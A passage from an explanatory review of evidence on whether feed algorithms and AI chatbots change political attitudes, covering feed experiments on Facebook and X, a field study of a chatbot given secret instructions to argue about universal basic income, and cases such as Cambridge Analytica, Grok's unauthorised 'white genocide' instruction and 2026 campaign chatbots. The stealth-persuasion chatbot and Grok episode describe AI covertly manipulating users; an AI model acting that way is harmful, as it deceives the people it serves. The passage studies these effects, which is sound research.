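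Participants also had no history with the chatbot that tried to persuade them. People who have used a chatbot for a year to plan meals and write letters may trust it more and respond differently to its political arguments. Single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot don't test this. Familiarity could make a chatbot more persuasive or less, since people might stop trusting an assistant that started campaigning.

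Most of the experiments measured only participants' attitudes toward the policy, petition or candidate the chatbot had discussed, so they can't show whether participants' worldviews changed.

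## Field experiments on live feeds and an everyday chatbot

To see what happens outside surveys, researchers have changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people on Facebook, Instagram and X. One team built a chatbot and instructed it to slip political arguments into people's everyday conversations with it for eight weeks.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly chosen volunteers spent three months with a chronological feed, newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. If ranking by predicted engagement pushes people towards extremes, as Russell argues, removing it might have made their views slightly less extreme.

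People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on the issues, or in affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters). The chronological feed showed less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content, so helpful and harmful changes could have cancelled out.

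Another of the experiments tested the idea that feeds polarise people by surrounding them with those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got about half of all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15% from sources on the other side. In a study of 23,377 volunteers, they ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months, which cut those sources' share of content from about 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

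Posts from sources with no clear leaning replaced much of the lost content, so people did not see much more from opponents. Political posts also made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, so a ranking change could affect little political content. When like-minded posts did appear, people in the treatment group were more likely to react to them than before.

Experiments like these change the feeds of a few volunteers but not the rest of the platform. The volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds and passed on what they saw there, and politicians and publishers kept writing for the ranking system. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the work of Guess and colleagues. It also reports that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after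 reading tweets from a chronological feed. That study recorded feelings right after each tweet and did not establish whether they lasted.

Meta's involvement is a further complication. Nyhan and colleagues say that the academics had final say over the analysis and that Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called the studies rigorous, but according to Iyer, Wagner also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

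### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took the ranked feed away from people who already had it. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so researchers could test the effects of switching the ranked feed on or off without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked active American users which feed they already used, then paid each of them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 users completed the experiment.

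About three-quarters of participants had already been using the ranked feed, so the evidence about turning the algorithm on comes from the other 1,206. About half of them switched to the ranked feed, and the rest did not. The table gives effects in standard deviations. In the political attitude rows, positive numbers mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
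|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| **All political attitudes combined** | **+0.12** | **+0.02** |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation, while turning it off had no significant effect on any outcome. The combined shift of 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched were also 7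 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

These are intention-to-treat effects. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stuck to their assigned feed, so the effect on people who used their assigned feed is only slightly larger. The sample was too small to compare groups of users reliably, but the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

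To find out how the algorithm changed the feed, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both the ranked and the chronological feed. The ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes on average. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. The feeds differed most in the types of account they showed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the ranked one.

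The experiment can't show whether X set out to make its users more conservative. Ranking by engagement could produce a tilt towards right-wing content by accident if conservative posts attracted more reactions. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found such a tilt on Twitter before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why switching off might not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ana switches to the ranked feed and it shows her a post by an activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everything from the accounts she follows.

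The data fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one went on to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people had been shown a chronological feed again, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched (uncertainty range about 3 to 15 points). People who turned the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

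This could explain why the X experiment and the Meta studies had different results. By 2020, Facebook's ranking had already had years to influence which pages people followed and which groups they joined. Replacing it for three months would leave most of those choices in place, so attitudes might stay the same even if the algorithm had helped form them.

But followed accounts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share of people following any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a small group to explain a lasting effect across the whole sample. Opinions may also outlast the posts that produced them. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, which would be the most direct test.

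The two groups also differed before the experiment. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and people who had chosen it were older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that less visible traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to new content. Facebook also differs from X in its users and content, so the Meta studies might have found nothing for reasons unrelated to what people follow.

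The shift on X covered several subjects, so it was broader than a change of opinion on one policy, but it is not enough to show that people adopted a new worldview. Party loyalty did not change, and the questions were about prominent news stories that the feed probably covered. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people also changed their minds about subjects that had not appeared in their feeds.

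X has changed its ranking algorithm since 2023, and no comparable experiment has tested the transformer-based version whose code it released in 2026. The conservative tilt could have grown, shrunk or reversed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms can change their algorithms at any time, even during a study, without telling researchers.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Neither Meta's feed experiments nor the X experiment changed affective polarisation, but each altered many things about the feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

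Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. The software then rearranged the feed, which added about three seconds when a person first opened it. This approach needs no help from the platform, and CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that platforms rarely provide it.

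The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in July and August 2024, and the software did not change their feeds for the first three days. In one experiment, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by about 90%. In the other, it added hostile posts that came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

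| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth, asked inside the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked inside the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked inside the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these effects were statistically significant, and the effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The changes in emotion had faded by the final survey. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

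Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point gain in warmth with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison helps convey the size of the gain, but the hostility has been rising for decades, and nobody knows whether the gain would have lasted another week. Its confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be trivial.

Two differences may explain why this experiment changed feelings about the other party when Meta's did not. It targeted a specific kind of post rather than everything from like-minded sources. Its participants also saw a larger share of posts about politics or social issues, about 32% compared with about 7% for the median Facebook user. Part of that gap comes from the choice of sample, because Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose X feeds contained hardly any politics.

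Whether a company could afford such a change depends partly on engagement. Neither experiment had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but an experiment with 1,256 people could easily miss a half-percent loss in viewing time, which Kuaishou would consider important. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder ones, although political posts in general attracted more than other posts.

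### A chatbot that argued in passing

A chatbot's owner could try something similar by changing the instructions the model follows in every conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built. Like commercial products, it had web search, voice conversations and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, so the new one would know something about them from the start.

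The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first spent four weeks using the chatbot, which had no instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everybody. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. A control group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. A stealth group got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of UBI. The remaining group kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

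The chatbot's secret instructions were to add one or two sentences about UBI where they fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and otherwise to leave the subject alone. Suppose Ana opposes UBI and asks for help comparing two part-time jobs. The chatbot would compare them, then perhaps mention that some people want a guaranteed income so that workers can afford to turn down bad jobs. If she asked for a soup recipe, the chatbot would give her one without mentioning UBI.

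Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected it to be easy to argue about. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians seldom discuss it, and it relates to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it as a response to job losses. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
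| Change in attitudes towards UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The stealth effect is statistically significant only because the researchers planned in advance to test for movement in one direction only. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The 1-point change in support for the monthly payment can't be distinguished from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of the effect building up.

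### Few openings and little effect

The chatbot could argue only when a relevant topic came up in conversation, which was rare. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen a mention of UBI. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot still mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

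Even a mention did not always amount to an argument. The chatbot often began its case against UBI by acknowledging the policy's benefits, for example. Among people who took the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people whom the arguments reached:

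0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 SD, calculated from unrounded figures. The method assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never received an argument. Even among people who did receive one, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the overt conversation, so the rarity of arguments alone can't explain the weak result.

The length of the arguments probably matters, since two sentences in an answer about part-time jobs can't present much evidence and don't respond to Ana's objections. Receiving more arguments did not seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to make an argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings received an average of 1.9 arguments, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest,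 yet their attitudes changed no more. This is weak evidence about heavy repetition, since hardly anyone received many arguments.

Timing also makes the overt conversation look more effective. The researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas many people in the stealth group had last read about UBI days or weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. People's own use of the chatbot determined who was in that group, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 SD of it would remain after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

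For just over a week in July, before the UBI experiment, researchers paid people on the same platform to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot. It either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the difference was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. People did not know that the chatbot had been instructed to take a side, so secrecy by itself doesn't prevent persuasion. The main difference from the UBI experiment was that the researchers supplied the topic.

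### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

Without such payments, few conversations are political. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, 0.7% of conversations were about the war in Iran, 0.3% about immigration and 0.04% about abortion. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Only about 0.7% of conversations were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though the experiment ran during the campaign.

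People also seem to discuss elections rarely when they use commercial chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of them, and politics, public policy or social issues of any kind came up in just under 6%. In about one conversation in 10,000, the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At the 0.5% rate, a person who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting roughly once every five months.

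These percentages describe the average user. At that rate, a product with 100 million conversations a week would still receive about 10,000 requests for voting advice. Those users would have raised the subject themselves, so the chatbot could give a full argument without seeming to intrude. But Velez and colleagues suspect that people who discuss politics with a chatbot already follow politics closely and are harder to persuade.

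### Users' reactions

An operator could create more chances to persuade by having the chatbot raise politics unprompted, but people would be more likely to notice, as they did with Grok in May 2025. Even the restrained version aroused some suspicion. Compared with the control group, the stealth group agreed more that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less inclined to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The two groups did not differ detectably in their reported trust in the chatbot or in the number of messages they sent.

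These reactions are small, and people might not act on them, but they are larger than the effect on attitudes towards UBI. This suggests that a company that depends on satisfied customers would lose more than it gained by persuading them this way. People noticed the overt persuasion far more, rating that conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat for trying to persuade them.

Velez and colleagues also took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention UBI and generated a new reply to each under the overt instructions. They scored both sets of replies with an open-source reward model that predicts which answers users prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher on average, and 0.76 SD higher when the overt reply also mentioned UBI. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to train it not to campaign openly. The same training might not remove brief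 asides, which lower approval less but also persuade less.

### Easier and harder than a real campaign

Several aspects of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. UBI is less divisive than most issues in an election, and the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They also added features that steered users towards the economy. With only the original features, reaching 60% of the stealth group would have taken about 11 more weeks, if exposure had continued at the pace of the previous fortnight.

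Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The chatbot followed a written instruction and had not been trained to persuade, unlike those that Hackenburg and colleagues trained with a reward model. In a separate survey experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 changed attitudes towards UBI by 0.82 SD and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56 SD, but only 28% of participants in the field experiment ever used the mode that ran on Claude. Participants had been using the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive material. A real operator would give no warning, and could also choose slanted sources for web searches or tilt the chatbot's answers across many subjects instead of promoting one policy.

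That last strategy would be closer to spreading a worldview, but the experiment did not test it. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it. It would also give the chatbot many more chances to influence users. The X experiment allows only a rough comparison, because the two experiments measured different attitudes in different people. Its ranked feed changed much of what people saw every day and shifted their political attitudes by 0.12 SD, more than three times the stealth effect.

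Adding a paragraph to a popular chatbot's instructions costs its operator almost nothing, so an average effect of 0.034 SD could be worthwhile, much as an advertiser can profit from an ad that changes very few people. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect the effect to be smaller on the issues that decide elections.

### Getting used to a personal adviser

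Four weeks may be too short for people to come to rely on a chatbot, and they might trust one sooner if it remembers them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effects of such personalisation by having 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

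Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation contributed little to these changes. Closeness rose by about 0.19 SD per session across all three versions, with no significant difference between them. People with either personalised version were less willing to take its advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD, though the gap narrowed later. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the version with memory had nothing to remember, so the instructions telling it to personalise may have put people off instead.

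In an exploratory analysis, memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. People disclosed personal information more often over time with every version of the chatbot, but the increase was fastest with the one that remembered earlier conversations. Their own reports of how much they had shared did not differ between versions, so they may not have noticed. If the finding holds up, a chatbot with memory would gradually collect more of the information that an operator could use to choose arguments.

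By the end of the experiment, participants were also more accepting of people seeking friendship and care from chatbots, and especially of people sharing intimate information with them. The researchers report that people who used the chatbot without personalisation, or the one with memory, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not.

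These are changes in general beliefs about how to live with chatbots, and they followed conversations that were not meant to persuade anyone. However, all three groups talked to a chatbot, so the study had no comparison group that went without one for the week. Some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice, or from spending five days thinking about relationships. The conversations were not about politics, and Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether people who grew closer to the chatbot would find it more persuasive on other subjects.

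## Reports of deliberate attempts to change worldviews

Velez and colleagues warned their participants, randomised them and published the result, an effect of 0.034 SD. Consultancies, churches, governments and campaigns that set out to change beliefs rarely do any of these things. Most of the public evidence about their work comes from regulators, journalists and the operators, and most of the figures are counts of people who saw, clicked or replied. Nobody has published a comparison with a randomised control group for any of the six cases below.

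| Attempt | Who acted | What the system did | What anyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2014–2016 | A political consultancy | Predicted voters' personality and party leaning | Accuracy of the predictions |
| Redirect Method, from 2016 | Jigsaw, a Google unit, and the firm Moonshot | Placed ads beside searches for extremist material | Views and clicks |
| Religious outreach | Churches and a data company | Picked out people likely to respond | Contacts |
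| China's 2022 rules | State regulators | Gave approved content prominent places | Companies' compliance |
| Grok, May 2025 | Somebody at xAI, never named | Followed a written instruction | Nothing published |
| Campaign chatbots, 2026 | Campaigns and their suppliers | Answered voters' texts, sometimes arguing for a candidate | Replies and length of conversation |

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a British group that sold data-driven campaigning to American Republicans. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted a "psychographic" method of fitting messages to voters' personalities. The company claimed to have helped Ted Cruz win early primaries in 2016 and Donald Trump win the presidency. CNN (2018) reported that Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, dismissed this as "an overblown sales pitch", although he had been more complimentary just after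 the election.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct what the company had done. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan used the quiz answers and users' likes to model personality, then gave SCL data or predictions on about 30 million American voters. SCL matched these to its own files by name, date of birth and location. It added predicted scores for party leaning and other traits, and grouped similar people as possible targets for ads.

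SCL's system was less impressive than its marketing suggested. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The largest data set the ICO found evidence of had about 3,000 data points on 100 million people. SCL used algorithms from free, widely used software libraries. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and some of its staff doubted them.

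SCL chose the models that most accurately predicted voters' traits. Nothing in the ICO's account suggests that the models were trained on whether an ad had changed anyone's mind, so the system was further from automated persuasion than Meta's AdLlama, which was trained on clicks. The ICO could not establish whether any particular part of a campaign used Kogan's data. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum because it covered American voters, and it found no involvement by the company in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party.

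Cambridge Analytica's clients were unimpressed. Todd Wilcox, who ran a conservative fundraising group, said "we didn't see any evidence it worked", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Cambridge Analytica a digital Svengali or snake-oil salesman?* (2018). BuzzFeed News' *The Truth About The Trump Data Team* drew on interviews with 13 former employees, campaign staff and rival consultants, whose accounts suggested that the Trump campaign had not used the company's psychological method and that the company had never shown that the method worked.

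Some of these people had reasons to play down the company's role, since consultants compete for credit after a victory. The ICO also found signs that SCL had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee, which makes the most categorical denials harder to accept. The ICO was looking for breaches of data law, so it did not test whether the ads persuaded anyone. The misuse of data is well established. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and Nix is barred from running a British company for seven years. Whether the ads persuaded voters has not been established, and the controlled trials of personality matching give little reason to think the ads had a powerful effect.

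### Advertising against extremism

The Redirect Method aims to move people away from a set of beliefs. The European Commission (2023) says it uses targeted advertising to connect people who search for harmful content with "constructive alternative messages". Jigsaw and Moonshot first tried it in 2016. Someone who searches for a terrorist group's videos sees an ad that seems relevant but leads to existing material that argues against the group, such as testimony from people who have left it.

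Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reported that the strategy "worked on 1,300 people out of 56,000 attempts", or 2.3%, and was 20% more effective than the average ad on Google search. The comparison with other search ads suggests that "worked" meant "got a click". Other campaigns had similar rates. Euronews (2018) reported that about 3% of people who saw Moonshot's ads on jihadism clicked on them. A Washington Institute article reported that a campaign in every American county between May and November 2019 drew more than 200,000 views and about 4,500 clicks, a little over 2%.

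RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated a version of the method. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), people clicked on the ads about as often as on most ads, and the researchers could not show whether the ads changed anybody's beliefs or behaviour.

Clicks are especially hard to interpret here. A person who searches for "join Oath Keepers", an American militia, may be a recruit, a reporter or a worried parent. The ad may also look like what the person was searching for, so a click can simply be a mistake. Moonshot's report on a Canadian campaign acknowledges that people are less likely to stay if an ad leads to something very different from what they wanted. Using other people's videos is also risky, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021).

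Moonshot did use a comparison group for one finding, that people who searched for far-right topics were 48% more likely than other people to click on ads for mental health services. This is useful to anyone who wants to offer them help, but it doesn't measure how the ads affected them.

According to a paper listed on VOX-Pol's *Redirect Method* page, most evaluations of such "counterspeech" rely on limited measures of reach and engagement. Google could run a better trial by withholding the ads from a random half of eligible searchers, as Meta does in a Lift test, and comparing what the two halves search for over the following months. This would still measure behaviour rather than beliefs, but fewer searches for recruitment videos among people shown the ads would be far better evidence than clicks.

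### Religious outreach

Churches seek to change people's worldviews, since a person who takes up a faith may come to see marriage, money and death differently. Some have adopted commercial methods to find people who might join. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2021 that Gloo, a technology company in Colorado, used purchased consumer data to help American churches find people who might be going through a crisis, such as a failing marriage or an addiction, and might therefore welcome an invitation. *He Gets Us*, a national advertising campaign about Jesus that began in 2022, has advertised during the Super Bowl and directs interested viewers to people they can talk to.

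The operators can count views, visits and requests for contact. A church can also record who is still attending a year later, which is closer to measuring a change of worldview than anything in Cambridge Analytica's files. But people in a crisis are more likely to turn to religion anyway, just as Ana was going to buy bicycle lights before she saw the ad, so attendance doesn't show what the ads achieved. The ad also only starts the process, and the pastor and congregation are responsible for the rest of the result.

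### Instructions from the owner

China's government can tell companies what their feeds must favour, so it doesn't need to buy ads. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, require services to uphold "mainstream values", spread "positive energy", and show content that fits those values in prominent places such as home pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. In practice, mainstream values are those that the Communist Party approves of. A company could comply by having editors fill those places by hand or by giving approved posts a bonus in the ranking formula. The rules also require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

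Regulators can check whether approved posts appear in the right places, but this doesn't show whether people read or believe them. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, because the rules apply to the whole country at once. People see similar messages at school and in the news, and users who agree with the government may have done so before they used the app.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it answers questions in public on X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The company promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them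 without review. It did not name the person responsible.

The change took only a piece of text, with no training. xAI released no data on whether users' opinions changed, and many users saw the claim alongside other people's mockery of it. But the episode shows that one person with access can, within hours, change what a widely used chatbot says. Users noticed the remarks because they were so out of place. Velez and colleagues built a more discreet chatbot that people barely noticed, but it had few chances to argue.

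### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first American midterms in which campaigns could use chatbots that had beaten expert persuaders in experiments, but the largest sums went to ordinary ads produced with AI tools. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. By the end of the campaign, campaigns had spent $187 million on promoting such ads, and Republican-affiliated groups had made 90% of them, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The label "AI-generated" describes how somebody made the pictures, not whether a system had learned which ones persuade people.

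Political campaigns have used AI chatbots to text voters. A Republican strategist explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The campaign supplies the approved material. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used one, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that somebody had listened to them.

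The best-documented example comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election earlier in the year. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to discuss the record of Chris Taylor, the candidate the group supported. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* notes that Taylor won by a large margin, but no published comparison shows how the same voters would have behaved without the texts. Even if one in ten of the people who replied had been persuaded to vote for Taylor, the chatbot would have won only about a thousand votes.

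Suppliers give more flattering figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, which sells such chatbots, told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That is lower than the response rate he gave, but both figures could be right if the firm texted people several times or if many replies were only requests to stop.

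A feature in *Science* also reported a reply rate of about 1%, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, had predicted this difficulty. He told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

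Campaigns also tried to influence ordinary chatbots' answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, commissioned from the marketing company Evertune. In Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, chatbots explained the Republican case more coherently than the Democratic one, which the researchers attributed to Republicans repeating a more consistent message. The researchers advised campaigns to treat their websites as reference works and to write pages that start from a voter's problem.

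The study measured citations and the content of answers, so it can't show that better-organised pages won Ossoff any votes. Evertune also makes money from this kind of work. It estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 questions about politics a week. That looks low compared with the share of political conversations that Anthropic found on Claude, probably because Evertune counted a narrower kind of question. Still, the approach avoids the problem that made most of the texts fail, because the voter has already chosen to ask.

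### The argument from missing effects

Two weeks after the election, the blogger Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasion seen in experiments had not carried over to the world. Tadepalli started from the June version of the study of debaters and canvassers, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use technology that good, some of it should visibly be working.

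Tadepalli found little sign that AI messages had changed many minds. Campaigns admitted that AI-generated ads had not been very effective. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted had replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those had stayed engaged for an hour or more. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so if AI messages had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

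OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five foreign operations, which also had little reach. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli argues that such messages have less effect outside experiments because people can ignore them, whereas participants in experiments have agreed to give them their attention.

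Simon (2026) had made a similar case in September in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading a willing listener, and that changing a settled view is harder still. Simon compares a ten-point change to someone entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

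Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign could therefore persuade about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many people with the same budget. That would matter in a close race, but the advantage is much smaller than one might expect from the near-zero cost of generating text.

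The low reach is convincing evidence, since a post that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. High reach would have proved much less, for the same reason that clicks on the Redirect Method's ads prove little. The polls are the weakest evidence. Suppose one in ten people who replied to the chatbot changed their vote, which is a generous assumption. With a reply rate of 1.7%, that is 0.17% of everyone texted, enough to move the margin among them by about a third of a point. A poll with an error of four points couldn't detect an effect that small. Republicans might also have lost by more without their ads.

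So the election results rule out a technology that can change millions of votes on demand, but the chatbots may have worked as well on the few people who talked to them as they did on paid participants.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) weighs the same mixed evidence and guesses that current AI systems rank somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. That is lower than the experiments alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little has happened outside them. The ranking is reasonable given that Linch's definition of persuasion includes winning attention and building relationships, but it would be too low under a narrower definition that covered only the ability to persuade people who are already listening.

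### Whether hidden influence could explain the gap

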